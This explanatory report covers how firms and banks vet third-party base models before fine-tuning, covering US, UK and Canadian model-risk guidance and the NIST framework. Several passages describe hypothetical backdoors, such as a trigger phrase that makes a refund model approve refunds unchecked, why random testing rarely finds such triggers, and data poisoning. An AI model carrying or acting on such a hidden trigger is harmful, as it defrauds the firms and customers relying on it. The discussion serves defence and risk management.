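# How firms vet third-party base models before fine-tuning, and what the checks can detect

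## What a firm takes on when it builds on someone else's model

A base model is a large AI model that one organisation trains and others adapt to their own tasks. Training one from scratch takes computing power, data and specialist staff that few companies have, so a firm that wants a customer-service chatbot or a coding assistant usually starts with one from a developer such as OpenAI, Alibaba or Meta. Some firms then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset of their own. Either way, the firm inherits whatever the developer put into the model, on purpose or not, and answers to its customers for the result.

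Due diligence is the set of checks a firm makes on a supplier and its product before relying on them. For ordinary suppliers, the established routine is to read the accounts, send a security questionnaire and have a lawyer review the contract. This routine suits language models poorly, mainly because a very long list of numbers determines a model's behaviour.

### Weights and source code

A language model works on tokens, fragments of text about the length of a short word. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats. It computes these probabilities mostly by multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of other numbers, called weights, layer after layer. The weights start out random. During training, a program feeds in trillions of tokens of real text, measures how badly the model predicted each next token, and adjusts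 every weight slightly to reduce the error.

The source code of such a model describes only the order of the multiplications, so two models with the same code can behave very differently because their weights differ. In ordinary software, a reviewer who wants to know when a shop's program refuses a refund can search the code for the rule. A file of weights has no such line. Any rule a model seems to follow is spread over many weights, each of which also contributes to unrelated behaviour, and how much each weight matters depends on the input text. Current downloadable models have from under 1 billion to nearly 3 trillion weights, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026). Someone who has the complete file therefore still has to run the model to learn what it does, and learns this only for the inputs they tried. Researchers have tools that recover some information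 directly from the weights, but none that produces a full list of a model's behaviours.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, within the limits of its licence. People often call such models "open source", but most don't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires an account of the training data. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included this account. There are exceptions, such as a national model that a Swiss public consortium released with its data and training code. But a firm that downloads a popular model should expect to get the weights and very little information about how they were trained.

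### Three ways of getting a model

The simplest way to build on someone else's model is through the developer's API (application programming interface), which lets the firm's software send text to the developer's servers and get text back. The firm never holds the weights. It can examine the model's answers, the developer's published documents and whatever the contract entitles it to see. It cannot easily tell whether the developer has changed the model since the firm tested it. Some developers promise to keep certain versions fixed, but the firm has to take that promise on trust. Some also sell fine-tuning through the API, and the fine-tuned weights normally stay on the developer's servers too.

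A firm that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines can inspect far more. Its engineers can check that the file is the one the developer published, scan it for malicious code, record the numbers passing through each layer as the model answers, and run as many tests as they can pay for. They can also keep the same version for years. They cannot see the training data unless the developer released it. They also take on deployment, scaling and maintenance work that an API provider would otherwise do. In a May 2026 survey of 1,494 developers, reported in SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, users of open models complained about these tasks much more than about the quality of the models.

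The third route is to have a hosting company, often a cloud provider, run the downloaded model. The firm can download and examine its own copy of the public file, but it cannot directly see whether the host runs an identical one. Hosts often quantise models, storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory, which can shift the answers a little. A host can also add filters or instructions. The firm can send the same questions to its own copy and the hosted one, which will expose a large difference but may well miss a small one.

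### How many firms do this, and why

Estimates of how far firms have adopted open-weight models vary greatly depending on whether they count tokens, spending or customers. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a gateway through which its customers send requests to many different models. According to Gillin, the open-weight share of the gateway's tokens rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that these models accounted for only 14% of estimated spending that August. In June, when they carried 29% of the tokens, roughly one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers had one in production, according to *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (Constellation Research, 2026). A fairly small number of heavy users probably accounts for much of the volume.

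Databricks, a data-platform company, saw a similar climb on its own gateway, from 7.3% of tokens in July to 30.9% in early November. Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026) points out that this is a share of traffic to models Databricks hosts, not a share of firms, and that growth had stalled since September while OpenAI was cutting its prices. The lowest figures are in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, from the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures, which puts open models at 19% of enterprise usage, up from 11% a year earlier, and 4% of spending. Menlo invests in Anthropic, which sells closed models, but its figures, like the others, show a much larger share of usage than of spending. Spending is a poor measure of use anyway, because a firm can download a model and pay its developer nothing. Airbnb and DoorDash told congressional investigators they had done this, according to IANS's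 *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

Far fewer developers fine-tune models than use them. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the Menlo study, reports that 10% of AI developers do any post-training (all training after the first large run, including fine-tuning), up from 6% in 2025. Of those, 91% rely on outside partners. Most firms that adapt a model therefore have two suppliers to check, the original developer and the partner that helps adapt it.

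Cost is the reason firms give most readily. The same account puts the average price of open models at about $0.13 per million tokens, against $0.70 for closed ones. Falconer (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better*, argues that control of data also matters, above all to hospitals, law firms and banks, which often aren't allowed to send records to an outside API, and that a firm with its own copy is less exposed if a vendor disappears or changes its terms. Falconer works for a software vendor, Confluent, but developers in the May survey also gave cost and privacy as their top reasons for choosing a model, according to Mozilla's summary. Customisation is the other big attraction, since a firm can train downloaded weights on its own material and keep the result. One software executive interviewed by Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid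 AI cost crunches*, was motivated by the worry that a lab selling access to its model might one day launch a competing product.

The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* also lists auditability among the attractions. This is partly true, because a firm that holds the weights can run checks that an API rules out, but auditing weights is very different from auditing source code.

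### What fine-tuning changes

Suppose a retailer wants a model to answer customers' questions about orders and refunds. It collects 20,000 past conversations with good replies and fine-tunes a base model on them. Training starts from the developer's weights, written θ₀, and repeats one step many times:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

L is the loss, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the good replies in a batch of examples. For each weight, the gradient ∇L gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. The learning rate η is a small number that keeps each step short.

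The retailer's model stays fairly close to the base model because fine-tuning takes short steps, and few of them compared with the original training. The loss also depends only on the retailer's 20,000 conversations, so if none of them brings out some behaviour of the base model, the training does not directly discourage that behaviour. The behaviour may still change as a side effect, because the same weights serve many purposes. For example, fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests even when nobody wanted that.

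Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a popular fine-tuning method that takes less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For example, a table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. B and A together hold 65,536 new numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. Because W itself doesn't change, everything the developer trained into it is still part of the fine-tuned model.

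In a joint report, the chairmen of the US House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on the CCP wrote that a model can pass into other products under new names, "each carrying the original model's training and behavior". This is too strong as a general rule, because fine-tuning is meant to change behaviour. It is still a sensible working assumption for a buyer, especially since researchers who planted hidden behaviours in models found that some survived further training.

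### The stages of a review

Firms have no single rule for vetting a model, and many skip steps. A full review usually starts with the checks that take the least effort and ends with those that take the most.

Vetting begins with intake, when someone records which model and version the firm wants to use, for what purpose and with what data, and names a person responsible. Many firms have not done this. In September 2026, VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) surveyed 102 people at or advising larger organisations, and 27% of those who answered could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight.

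The firm then asks the supplier what data went into the model, what tests the developer ran, and how it handles security problems. An API provider will usually send some response because it has a sales contract to protect. The developer of a free download has no obligation to answer, so the reviewer often has to rely on the published documentation.

The reviewer next checks the licence and the model's origin. Licences for open-weight models vary, and some restrict commercial use. The reviewer also tries to establish the model's provenance, the documented record of who made it, from what data and earlier models, and how it reached the firm. That record includes the model's lineage, the chain of earlier models and training steps that produced it. Lineages can be long. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen family alone had more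 than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Some firms keep the findings in an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software inside a product.

File checks examine the downloaded file but don't test how the model answers questions. Engineers compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the one the developer published. They also scan for executable code, because some file formats can run a program when opened.

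In behavioural tests, testers run the model on standard benchmarks and on examples of the firm's own work. They may add red-teaming, which means choosing inputs to make the model fail. They ought to repeat the tests after fine-tuning, since the retailer's customers will use the fine-tuned model, not the one described in the developer's documentation. This work takes skill, and 18% of developers in the Mozilla survey named evaluating or comparing models as a difficulty.

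If the results are good enough, the firm approves the model for a stated use, often with compensating controls, which are limits that reduce the harm from flaws the checks missed. The retailer might let its model propose a refund but have a separate program look up the order and send any refund above £50 to a member of staff. After launch, staff monitor the model by reading samples of real conversations, tracking complaints, and rerunning the tests whenever the model or its host changes.

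### Three kinds of flaw

What these checks can find depends on the kind of flaw, and the retailer's model can illustrate all three.

An accidental flaw is an unintended defect that shows up in ordinary use or tests. For example, the model might read 03/04 as 4 March when British customers mean 3 April, and so reject returns that arrived on time.

A context-dependent flaw, intended or not, appears only with certain topics, users or settings. For example, a model's answers about the returns policy might be correct in English, but its answers to customers who write in Polish might often include the false claim that they must pay the postage, because the Polish text in its training data came largely from shops with a different policy.

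The third kind, a backdoor, is deliberately hidden. Someone trains or edits the behaviour into a model, and it stays out of sight until a particular word, phrase or situation triggers it. For example, someone with access to the training could teach the model to approve any refund, without checking the order, when the message contains the words "copper heron ledger".

The same test is far more likely to reveal the date error than the postage error. If a flaw shows up in a fraction p of test conversations, the chance that n independent conversations reveal it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the retailer tests the model on 200 conversations drawn from its past customers. If the date error affects 2% of them, the chance of seeing it is about 98%. If one customer in 500 writes in Polish and the model gets the postage wrong in half of those conversations, p is 0.1% and the chance falls to about 18%. A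 tester who thinks to write 200 messages in Polish will find the problem almost at once, so testers need to know which contexts to try.

That remedy doesn't work for the backdoor. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and a million tests with a different phrase in each would cover only one in 125 million of them. The attacker could also choose a trigger that no tester would type.

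Some flaws don't fit neatly into one kind. A developer may deliberately train a model to avoid a political subject without trying to hide it. That flaw is intended, but it counts as context-dependent because anyone who asks about the subject will see it.

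## US bank guidance on model risk, and its 2026 exclusion of generative AI

Banks have vetted models for longer than most firms because much of their business depends on statistical estimates. A credit-scoring model, for example, estimates an applicant's chance of default from their income, debts and payment history. If its estimates are too low across a loan book, the bank loses money on thousands of loans at once. Banks developed model risk management to catch such errors. It involves listing the models in use, validating them (assessing whether they perform as expected and what their limits are), monitoring them and deciding who may approve them.

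The SR 11-7 letter was the main US guidance on model risk for fifteen years. In April 2026, bank regulators replaced it with guidance that excludes generative AI, which produces text or images. A bank that fine-tunes a language model can therefore draw on a mature method for managing model risk, but regulators have not officially said that the method applies.

### How SR 11-7 became a template

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the model risk guidance SR 11-7 in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced its replacement. The guidance was never law, but examiners compared banks' practices with it, and large banks set up validation departments to satisfy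 the examiners.

SR 11-7 identified two sources of model risk. A model may contain errors, or people may use a sound model for something it doesn't suit. The guidance called for banks to validate a model by examining its design, monitoring it in use and comparing its estimates with what later happened. It also called for "effective challenge", which meant criticism from people who had not built the model and had enough expertise and authority to force changes.

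Little of this is specific to finance. People can also question the assumptions behind an insurer's model of storm claims or a hospital's model of readmissions, and later check its estimates. The regulators didn't prescribe a particular statistical technique either, so the letter did not become outdated quickly. The US regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac issued similar guidance in 2013, followed by Canada's financial regulator in 2017 and Britain's in 2023. The playbook for the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, lists SR 11-7 as a reference.

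### What the agencies changed

All three agencies issued the same replacement text on 17 April 2026. It is SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation but drops much of the detail. According to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two texts, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), general principles have replaced detailed duties for boards and senior managers, a yearly policy review and a list of internal-audit tasks.

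The 2026 guidance defines a model more narrowly than the 2011 guidance, which covered any quantitative method that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The agencies added the word "complex", dropped mathematical theories from the list, and excluded simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The new definition covers a model that estimates the probability that a card payment is fraudulent, but not a program that rejects any payment above a fixed limit.

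The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. When the FDIC adopted the old guidance in 2017, it used a threshold of $1 billion. A smaller bank may still need the new guidance if it relies heavily on complex models or does unusual business for its size.

The agencies also state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. So a bank that skips validation breaks no rule by doing so, but it could face action if the omission leads to serious trouble. Examiners now have less room to give early warnings. In August the OCC and the FDIC adopted standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from process and documentation (Law360,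 *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*). By October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wanted regulators to scrap such policies because of AI-enabled risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

The guidance mentions generative AI only in its third footnote. There the agencies exclude generative models and agentic models, which take actions such as sending messages or moving money, and call both "novel and rapidly evolving." They say a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. The guidance still covers other AI models, such as a machine-learning fraud detector.

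The exclusion settles whether the guidance covers models that write text, which was unclear because a paragraph of text is hardly a "quantitative estimate". But the agencies don't define generative AI, so some cases are still uncertain. For example, a bank might fine-tune a downloaded language model to output only the probability that a complaint alleges fraud. Its weights would be almost the same as those of a model that writes text, but its output would look like that of an ordinary statistical model, so a cautious bank would validate it as one.

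Despite the exclusion, banks still have other obligations, including under fair-lending law, credit-reporting rules and New York's cybersecurity regulation, according to FINOS, an industry group for open-source software in finance. Insurance may not help much. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report that found significant gaps in standard policies' cover for generative AI.

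### What examiners ask in the meantime

In the April bulletin, the OCC said the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Regulators use such requests to collect evidence from banks and the public, often before writing new guidance. The agencies do not appear to have issued this one by early December 2026. State attorneys general are pressing Congress to reverse the agencies' exclusion of agentic AI from their guidance, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

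In June, examiners were asking banks in writing and in conversation how they used AI, but were not yet prescribing anything, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). Anand, Seers and Wilkes (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that by October the questions included whether banks deployed Chinese-developed technology and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. State examiners have their own list of questions, which Pape (2026) described in September in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

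On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a written framework for generative and agentic AI. The OCC calls the technology "super intelligence", the name an executive order gave to what the government had previously called AI, so the framework also covers ordinary chatbots. Its main idea is that controls could tighten as the consequences of failure grow, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. For example, a basic rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

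The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against its super intelligence framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The framework still gives banks a good idea of what an examiner might raise. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that certain principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for these systems. Banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their model risk work to how fast the system changes, how much its answers vary and how far it relies on outside models. So an OCC examiner may well ask how a bank validated a language model that the April guidance excludes.

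### The separate guidance on suppliers

A second set of guidance, which the three agencies issued jointly in 2023, covers third-party relationships and so bears on any model that comes from outside the bank. The Consumer Bankers Association's *CBA Comment on Docket OSTP TECH 2025 0067* (2025) lists its stages as planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring and termination. These stages suit a contract with an API provider, but only the first two suit a free download, because the bank must accept the licence as it stands, the developer provides no service to monitor, and termination amounts to deleting a file.

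The agencies want to replace this guidance too. In May 2026 bank trade groups called it "a strong foundation" and saw no need for large revisions (Consumer Bankers Association, *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable*, 2026). But in September the agencies and the credit union regulator proposed a shorter version. They have extended the comment period to 16 December (Newsroom America, *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026), and the 2023 text remains in place until they finish.

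Under the proposal, a bank would remain liable for regulated work its suppliers do, but it would have more freedom in how it checks them. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes two changes that could matter for base models. A bank could decide that other factors make up for a supplier's short history or refusal to share information, and it could work with other banks in a consortium. Many banks use the same few open-weight models, so a consortium could pay for one thorough examination of each model to replace the modest ones that every bank now runs separately.

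### Britain and Canada

Neither the British nor the Canadian counterpart of SR 11-7 contains an exclusion like the US footnote. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, brought its principles, SS1/23, into effect in May 2024 for banks that have permission to calculate their capital with their own models. SS1/23 defines a model to include qualitative outputs, so a written summary could count. One of its five principles covers ways to reduce the risk from models that perform poorly, including restrictions on their use.

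Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline applies to insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning. A bank that operates in Canada, the UK and the US may therefore have to treat the same language model as a model under Canadian and UK guidance but not, formally, under US guidance.

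### A worked example: summarising complaints

Suppose a US bank with $60 billion in assets receives 6,000 written complaints a month. It downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on 10,000 past complaints paired with staff-written summaries, and runs it on its own servers. The model writes a five-sentence summary of each new complaint for the employee who handles it, and managers get a monthly digest. The April guidance doesn't cover this model, but the bank applies the guidance anyway because it already has the staff and procedures, and its examiner may ask about the model.

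The bank first enters the model in its inventory, the central record of models in development or use. The entry holds the details that any firm should record at intake, plus the fine-tuning data. This step transfers easily to generative AI, but the same base model may also run a coding assistant and a search tool elsewhere in the bank, and a flaw in it could affect all three products. The agencies advise banks to assess risk in aggregate as well as model by model, so the bank should record the base model once and link it to every product that uses it.

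Next the bank decides how material the model is, which determines how much effort to put into the later steps. Materiality combines the model's purpose with its exposure, meaning how much its output matters to business decisions. For a credit model, a natural measure of exposure is the dollar value of the loans. For the complaint model, the bank might count the complaints that staff settle without reading the original letter. A bad summary wastes a few minutes if staff always read the letter, but it could cost a customer thousands of dollars if the summary determines which complaints reach the fraud team.

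This judgement can go out of date quickly, because people can use a language model for almost anything. Getting a credit-scoring model to price insurance requires rebuilding part of it, but an employee can get the complaint model to recommend compensation just by typing a different instruction. *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026) reports that banks were racing in April to understand the risks of such multi-purpose tools. The agencies advise banks to consider further analysis when they extend a model beyond its original application. To know when that happens, this bank could give employees a button that produces a summary, with no box for typing instructions.

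Validators then assess conceptual soundness, which means whether the model's design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. For a credit model, they might ask whether the loan data included a recession. For the bank's own fine-tuning, they can read the 10,000 examples, check whether any came from customers who write in Spanish, and find out whether the staff who wrote the summaries tended to soften accusations against colleagues. They cannot check the base model's training data this way, because it consists of trillions of tokens that the bank has never seen.

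The agencies accept that the theory behind some models is hard to examine, and suggest interpretability measures (ways of estimating what drove a model's output) or comparison with other models. The bank could run base models from several developers on the same complaints and study where their summaries differ. This would expose a model that is unusually bad at the task, but not a weakness that all the models share or that none of the test complaints reveals.

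Outcomes analysis compares a model's output with what happened. If a credit model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, about 20 should default, and 60 defaults would be strong evidence against the model. A complaint has no single correct summary, and two good ones may share hardly any phrases, so the bank must first decide what a good summary contains, such as the amount in dispute, the remedy the customer wants and any allegation of fraud or discrimination. Two employees then mark the same summaries separately. If they often disagree, the bank needs to improve the marking scheme before relying on the scores.

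Suppose they mark 400 summaries and find that 12 leave out something essential. The error rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.7% to 5.2%. This is a useful measure of accidental flaws, but it reveals little about rare kinds of complaint, just as the retailer's 200 test conversations revealed little about Polish customers. If 1% of letters allege discrimination, the sample contains only about four of them, so the bank should test 300 past discrimination complaints separately. If the model handles all 300 correctly, its true error rate on such letters is probably below 1%, because a model with a 1% error rate would have only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of making no errors.

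All of this assumes that future letters will resemble past ones. But anyone can write a complaint, and a person who knew that a certain phrase made the model describe a claim as already verified could include it in a letter. The bank would not be protected just because the phrase had never appeared in its archive.

After launch, monitoring shows whether the model still performs as expected. When the bank introduces a new credit card, for example, customers' letters will mention terms that were not in the fine-tuning data. Staff can grade a new sample of summaries every week and record how often complaint handlers correct one. They can also look for customers who write again because the bank ignored their main point. Running its own copy of the model makes monitoring easier for the bank, because the weights change only when the bank changes them.

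Effective challenge applies at every stage. The agencies want challengers to have expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about changes. The bank can arrange this for its own decisions. For example, a validator from outside the project can ask why the team chose a base model with no account of its training data, and can delay the launch until someone answers. But the base model's developer made most of the important design choices, and nobody there has to answer the validator. If the bank uses a second language model to grade the summaries and save labour, that model should come from a different developer, because related models may miss the same errors.

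The guidance's section on vendor products addresses part of this problem. The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but say the principles still apply. A bank should learn what it can about the product's design, development data and performance, have its own staff or an outside party validate the product, and keep checking the results. If the bank customises the product, it should document, justify and evaluate the changes.

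Fine-tuning is a form of customisation. A bank can record a new cut-off in a vendor's credit model in one line, but fine-tuning can alter billions of weights, so the bank documents the data, the settings and the starting version instead. It evaluates the changes by running the same tests on the base model and the fine-tuned one. The tests should cover abilities that the bank did not mean to change, such as ignoring instructions that a customer has slipped into a letter.

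### Controls for a model the bank can't fully validate

Validation generally comes before a model's first use, but the agencies allow exceptions, such as for an urgent business need. In that case a bank should pay more attention to the model's limitations, inform the people concerned and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use and closer monitoring. The agencies were describing a temporary gap in validation, but part of the gap is permanent for a base model whose developer keeps the training data private. The bank therefore has to keep these controls for as long as it uses the model.

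Restricting the model's permissions is the simplest limit. The complaint model only has to read one letter and return text, so it doesn't need access to customer accounts, email or the internet. Without that access, the worst it can do directly is mislead the employee who reads the summary.

The bank can also use an ordinary program to check that every amount, date and account number in a summary appears in the letter. This catches invented figures but not omissions, so another program could search the letters for words such as "fraud" or "discrimination" and send any matches to an employee to read in full. Staff might also read a random 5% of letters, which is 300 a month. If a flaw affects 60 letters a month, they have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If it affects two, the chance is about 10%. Reading more letters would improve these chances but reduce the time the summaries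 save.

The bank also needs a replacement plan. In SR 11-7, regulators wanted banks to prepare for a vendor model becoming unavailable. A downloaded model won't disappear, but its developer may stop fixing problems, or researchers may discover a serious flaw. The bank could set an error rate at which it will switch the model off, keep a second base model it has already tested, and make sure staff can handle complaints without summaries. It should also keep its 10,000 training examples so it can fine-tune the replacement.

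### Whether the old principles are enough

Many people in banking think the established principles can handle AI. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association called the 2011 guidance an effective foundation even for banks adopting AI, though its members also had an interest in keeping familiar rules. Harker (2026), who formerly led the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners have usable tools even without new rules.

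The argument has some force, because a bank can ask what a model is for, how much depends on it and who has criticised it without knowing how it works inside. Banks have also used credit scores for decades without seeing the vendors' exact formulas. Detailed rules for generative AI might also go out of date quickly. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece in American Banker, says regulators excluded generative AI because the technology changes too fast for a fixed framework, not because they think it needs no governance.

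The main objection to these principles is that they assume errors are honest. In the April guidance, the agencies attribute a model's inherent risk to its assumptions, complexity, input quality and data limits, and they warn about misuse. Their only example of a conflict of interest is between a bank's model developers and its validators. They do not discuss the possibility that a supplier, or someone who tampers with a supplier's data, might deliberately make the model fail in particular cases.

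The comparison with secret credit formulas also has limits. A vendor of credit scores has strong commercial reasons to make them accurate, and a score that depends on twenty known inputs leaves little room to hide anything. A language model accepts any text, which leaves much more room for hidden behavior. Validation works when test results are a good guide to performance in use, and a backdoor is designed to make those results misleading.

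In a spring 2026 report, the OCC listed data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, among the challenges of advanced AI, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). The examiners' question about Chinese-developed technology may reflect a similar concern, though a model's country of origin does not show whether it has a hidden flaw.

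A backdoor planted during a base model's original training could get past both a bank's validators, who test for mistakes, and its security staff, who look for intruders. Defenders of the old principles can reply that model risk management was never a bank's only protection, since banks rely on their security teams to deal with hostile outsiders. The OCC's November framework places the integrity of data and models under cybersecurity, as Morrison Foerster notes. But a security team can confirm that a file is the one the developer published without knowing what the developer, or someone who tampered with the training data, put into it.

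This objection applies less to the compensating controls because they don't depend on why a model fails. If the complaint model has no access to accounts, it cannot move money, whether a bad instruction comes from a training error or from sabotage. The controls protect less when an employee acts on the model's text. If a summary falsely describes a claim as verified and the employee pays it without opening the letter, the bank still loses the money.

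## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework applied to a bought-in model

The guidance that US bank regulators issued in April 2026 leaves out generative AI. A firm that wants official advice on it can turn to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose voluntary framework is open to organisations of any kind. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities. Map covers working out what a system is for, what it contains and whom it could harm. Measure covers testing, and Manage covers deciding what to do about the risks and monitoring them afterwards. Each function has numbered subcategories, such as Govern 6.1, that describe outcomes for the firm to reach.

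In July 2024 NIST added a companion to the framework for generative AI, NIST AI 600-1, which most people call the Generative AI Profile. A profile adapts the framework to one technology, sector or use. This one, formally titled *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), lists twelve risks and more than 200 suggested actions.

One of the twelve risks is "value chain and component integration", which arises when a firm builds a product from datasets, models and software that nobody vetted properly. NIST thinks generative AI makes this old problem worse, partly because the training data may be too large for people to check. Base models are also so hard to train that many firms reuse the same few, and a fault in one can spread to every product built on it. When a product goes wrong, it may be difficult to tell which component caused the problem.

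### What a firm would put on file

The NIST framework describes outcomes but doesn't specify which documents would show that a firm has achieved them, so the firm has to decide that itself. The table lists shortened versions of the subcategories that matter most to the retailer that fine-tunes a downloaded base model to answer questions about refunds, with examples of evidence it could keep.

| Subcategory | Outcome | Evidence the retailer could keep |
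|---|---|---|
| Govern 6.1 | Policies for risks from third parties, including infringement of their rights | A list of approved models and suppliers, a completed due-diligence form, and a lawyer's note on the licence |
| Govern 6.2 | Contingency plans for failures in high-risk third-party data or systems | An incident plan with a named owner, the result of the last rehearsal, and a way to send all refund questions to staff |
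| Map 4.1 | A method for mapping the technical and legal risks of each component | An AI bill of materials that covers the base model, its version, the fine-tuning data and the software |
| Measure 2.3 | Measured performance in conditions like those of real use | Benchmark scores for the candidate base models, and marked answers to past customers' questions |
| Measure 2.6 | Regular safety evaluations, and a system that can fail safely | Results on harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and a test with the order database offline |
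| Measure 2.7 | Evaluated and documented security and resilience | File hashes, a malware scan and a red-team report |
| Manage 3.1 | Regular monitoring of third-party resources, with documented controls | The developer's model card, a quarterly check for newly reported faults, and the £50 limit on automatic refunds |
| Manage 3.2 | Monitoring of the pre-trained model as part of routine maintenance | A record of the fine-tuning settings, weekly samples of answers, and an error rate at which the retailer will retire the model |

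The Govern outcomes suit a paid API better than a free download. NIST suggests contracts that let the buyer evaluate a supplier's processes and that require notice of serious incidents. It also suggests asking for software bills of materials and SSAE reports, in which an accountant assesses a supplier's controls. Without a contract, the retailer can only record that these safeguards are missing.

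Five separate actions call for firms to test a model again after they or someone else has fine-tuned it. One of these says firms should re-evaluate a fine-tuned model's safety features when its risk exceeds their tolerance, but most firms would learn that it does from the re-evaluation itself.

NIST also points out that the original base model helps trace faults. If the retailer's chatbot wrongly tells Polish customers to pay the postage, an engineer can give the base model the same messages and returns policy. If the base model makes the same mistake, the fault was probably already there when the retailer downloaded it. If it doesn't, the engineer should look first at the 20,000 training conversations.

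A small firm will not carry out 200 actions, so it has to choose. In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) found plenty of lists of AI risks, ranging from ten entries to thousands, but little guidance on which risks matter for a given use. The researchers, who work at IBM, propose starting from the use. For example, invented facts matter a great deal when a model summarises search results, but perhaps not at all when it helps someone brainstorm. By this reasoning, the retailer should spend most of its time on wrong answers about money and very little on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the first risk in NIST's list.

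### How the Berkeley profile makes the guidance concrete

A group led from the University of California, Berkeley, has written its own profile, with a shorter list of steps it considers the minimum. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* mainly for developers of the largest models, but they expect firms that build on those models to benefit too.

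They call for a firm to set limits on the risk it will accept, and to review all the minimum steps whenever it decides whether to proceed with a major stage. The retailer faces such a decision when it picks a base model, launches the chatbot, and first lets the chatbot's proposals lead to payments. Before testing, it might set a limit of one wrong refund amount in 500 conversations. If it then ran 1,500 realistic conversations without an error, it could be fairly confident of meeting that limit, by the same arithmetic as for the bank's discrimination complaints.

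The Berkeley group also has a rule for dividing work between a developer and its customers. Each should take on the tasks where it has enough information and ability to act usefully, or much more than the others have. The retailer knows its own returns policy, so it should test the answers in Polish. The developer should check the original training data for tampering, because it has that data.

The retailer can't tell from the chatbot's answers whether the developer did so, but it can ask. Barrett and colleagues say their profile can help firms judge how far a developer has followed good practice, and the retailer can easily turn most of the minimum steps into questions. One step is to keep track of important risks, such as vulnerabilities from data poisoning, even if nobody can measure them yet. The retailer could therefore ask which risks the developer identified but could not measure,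 and an answer of "none" would probably mean that the developer hadn't looked thoroughly.

### Which actions would lead someone to look for a hidden trigger

NIST's suggestions are well suited to finding accidental flaws. The realistic tests recommended in Measure 2.3 would very likely expose the retailer's date error.

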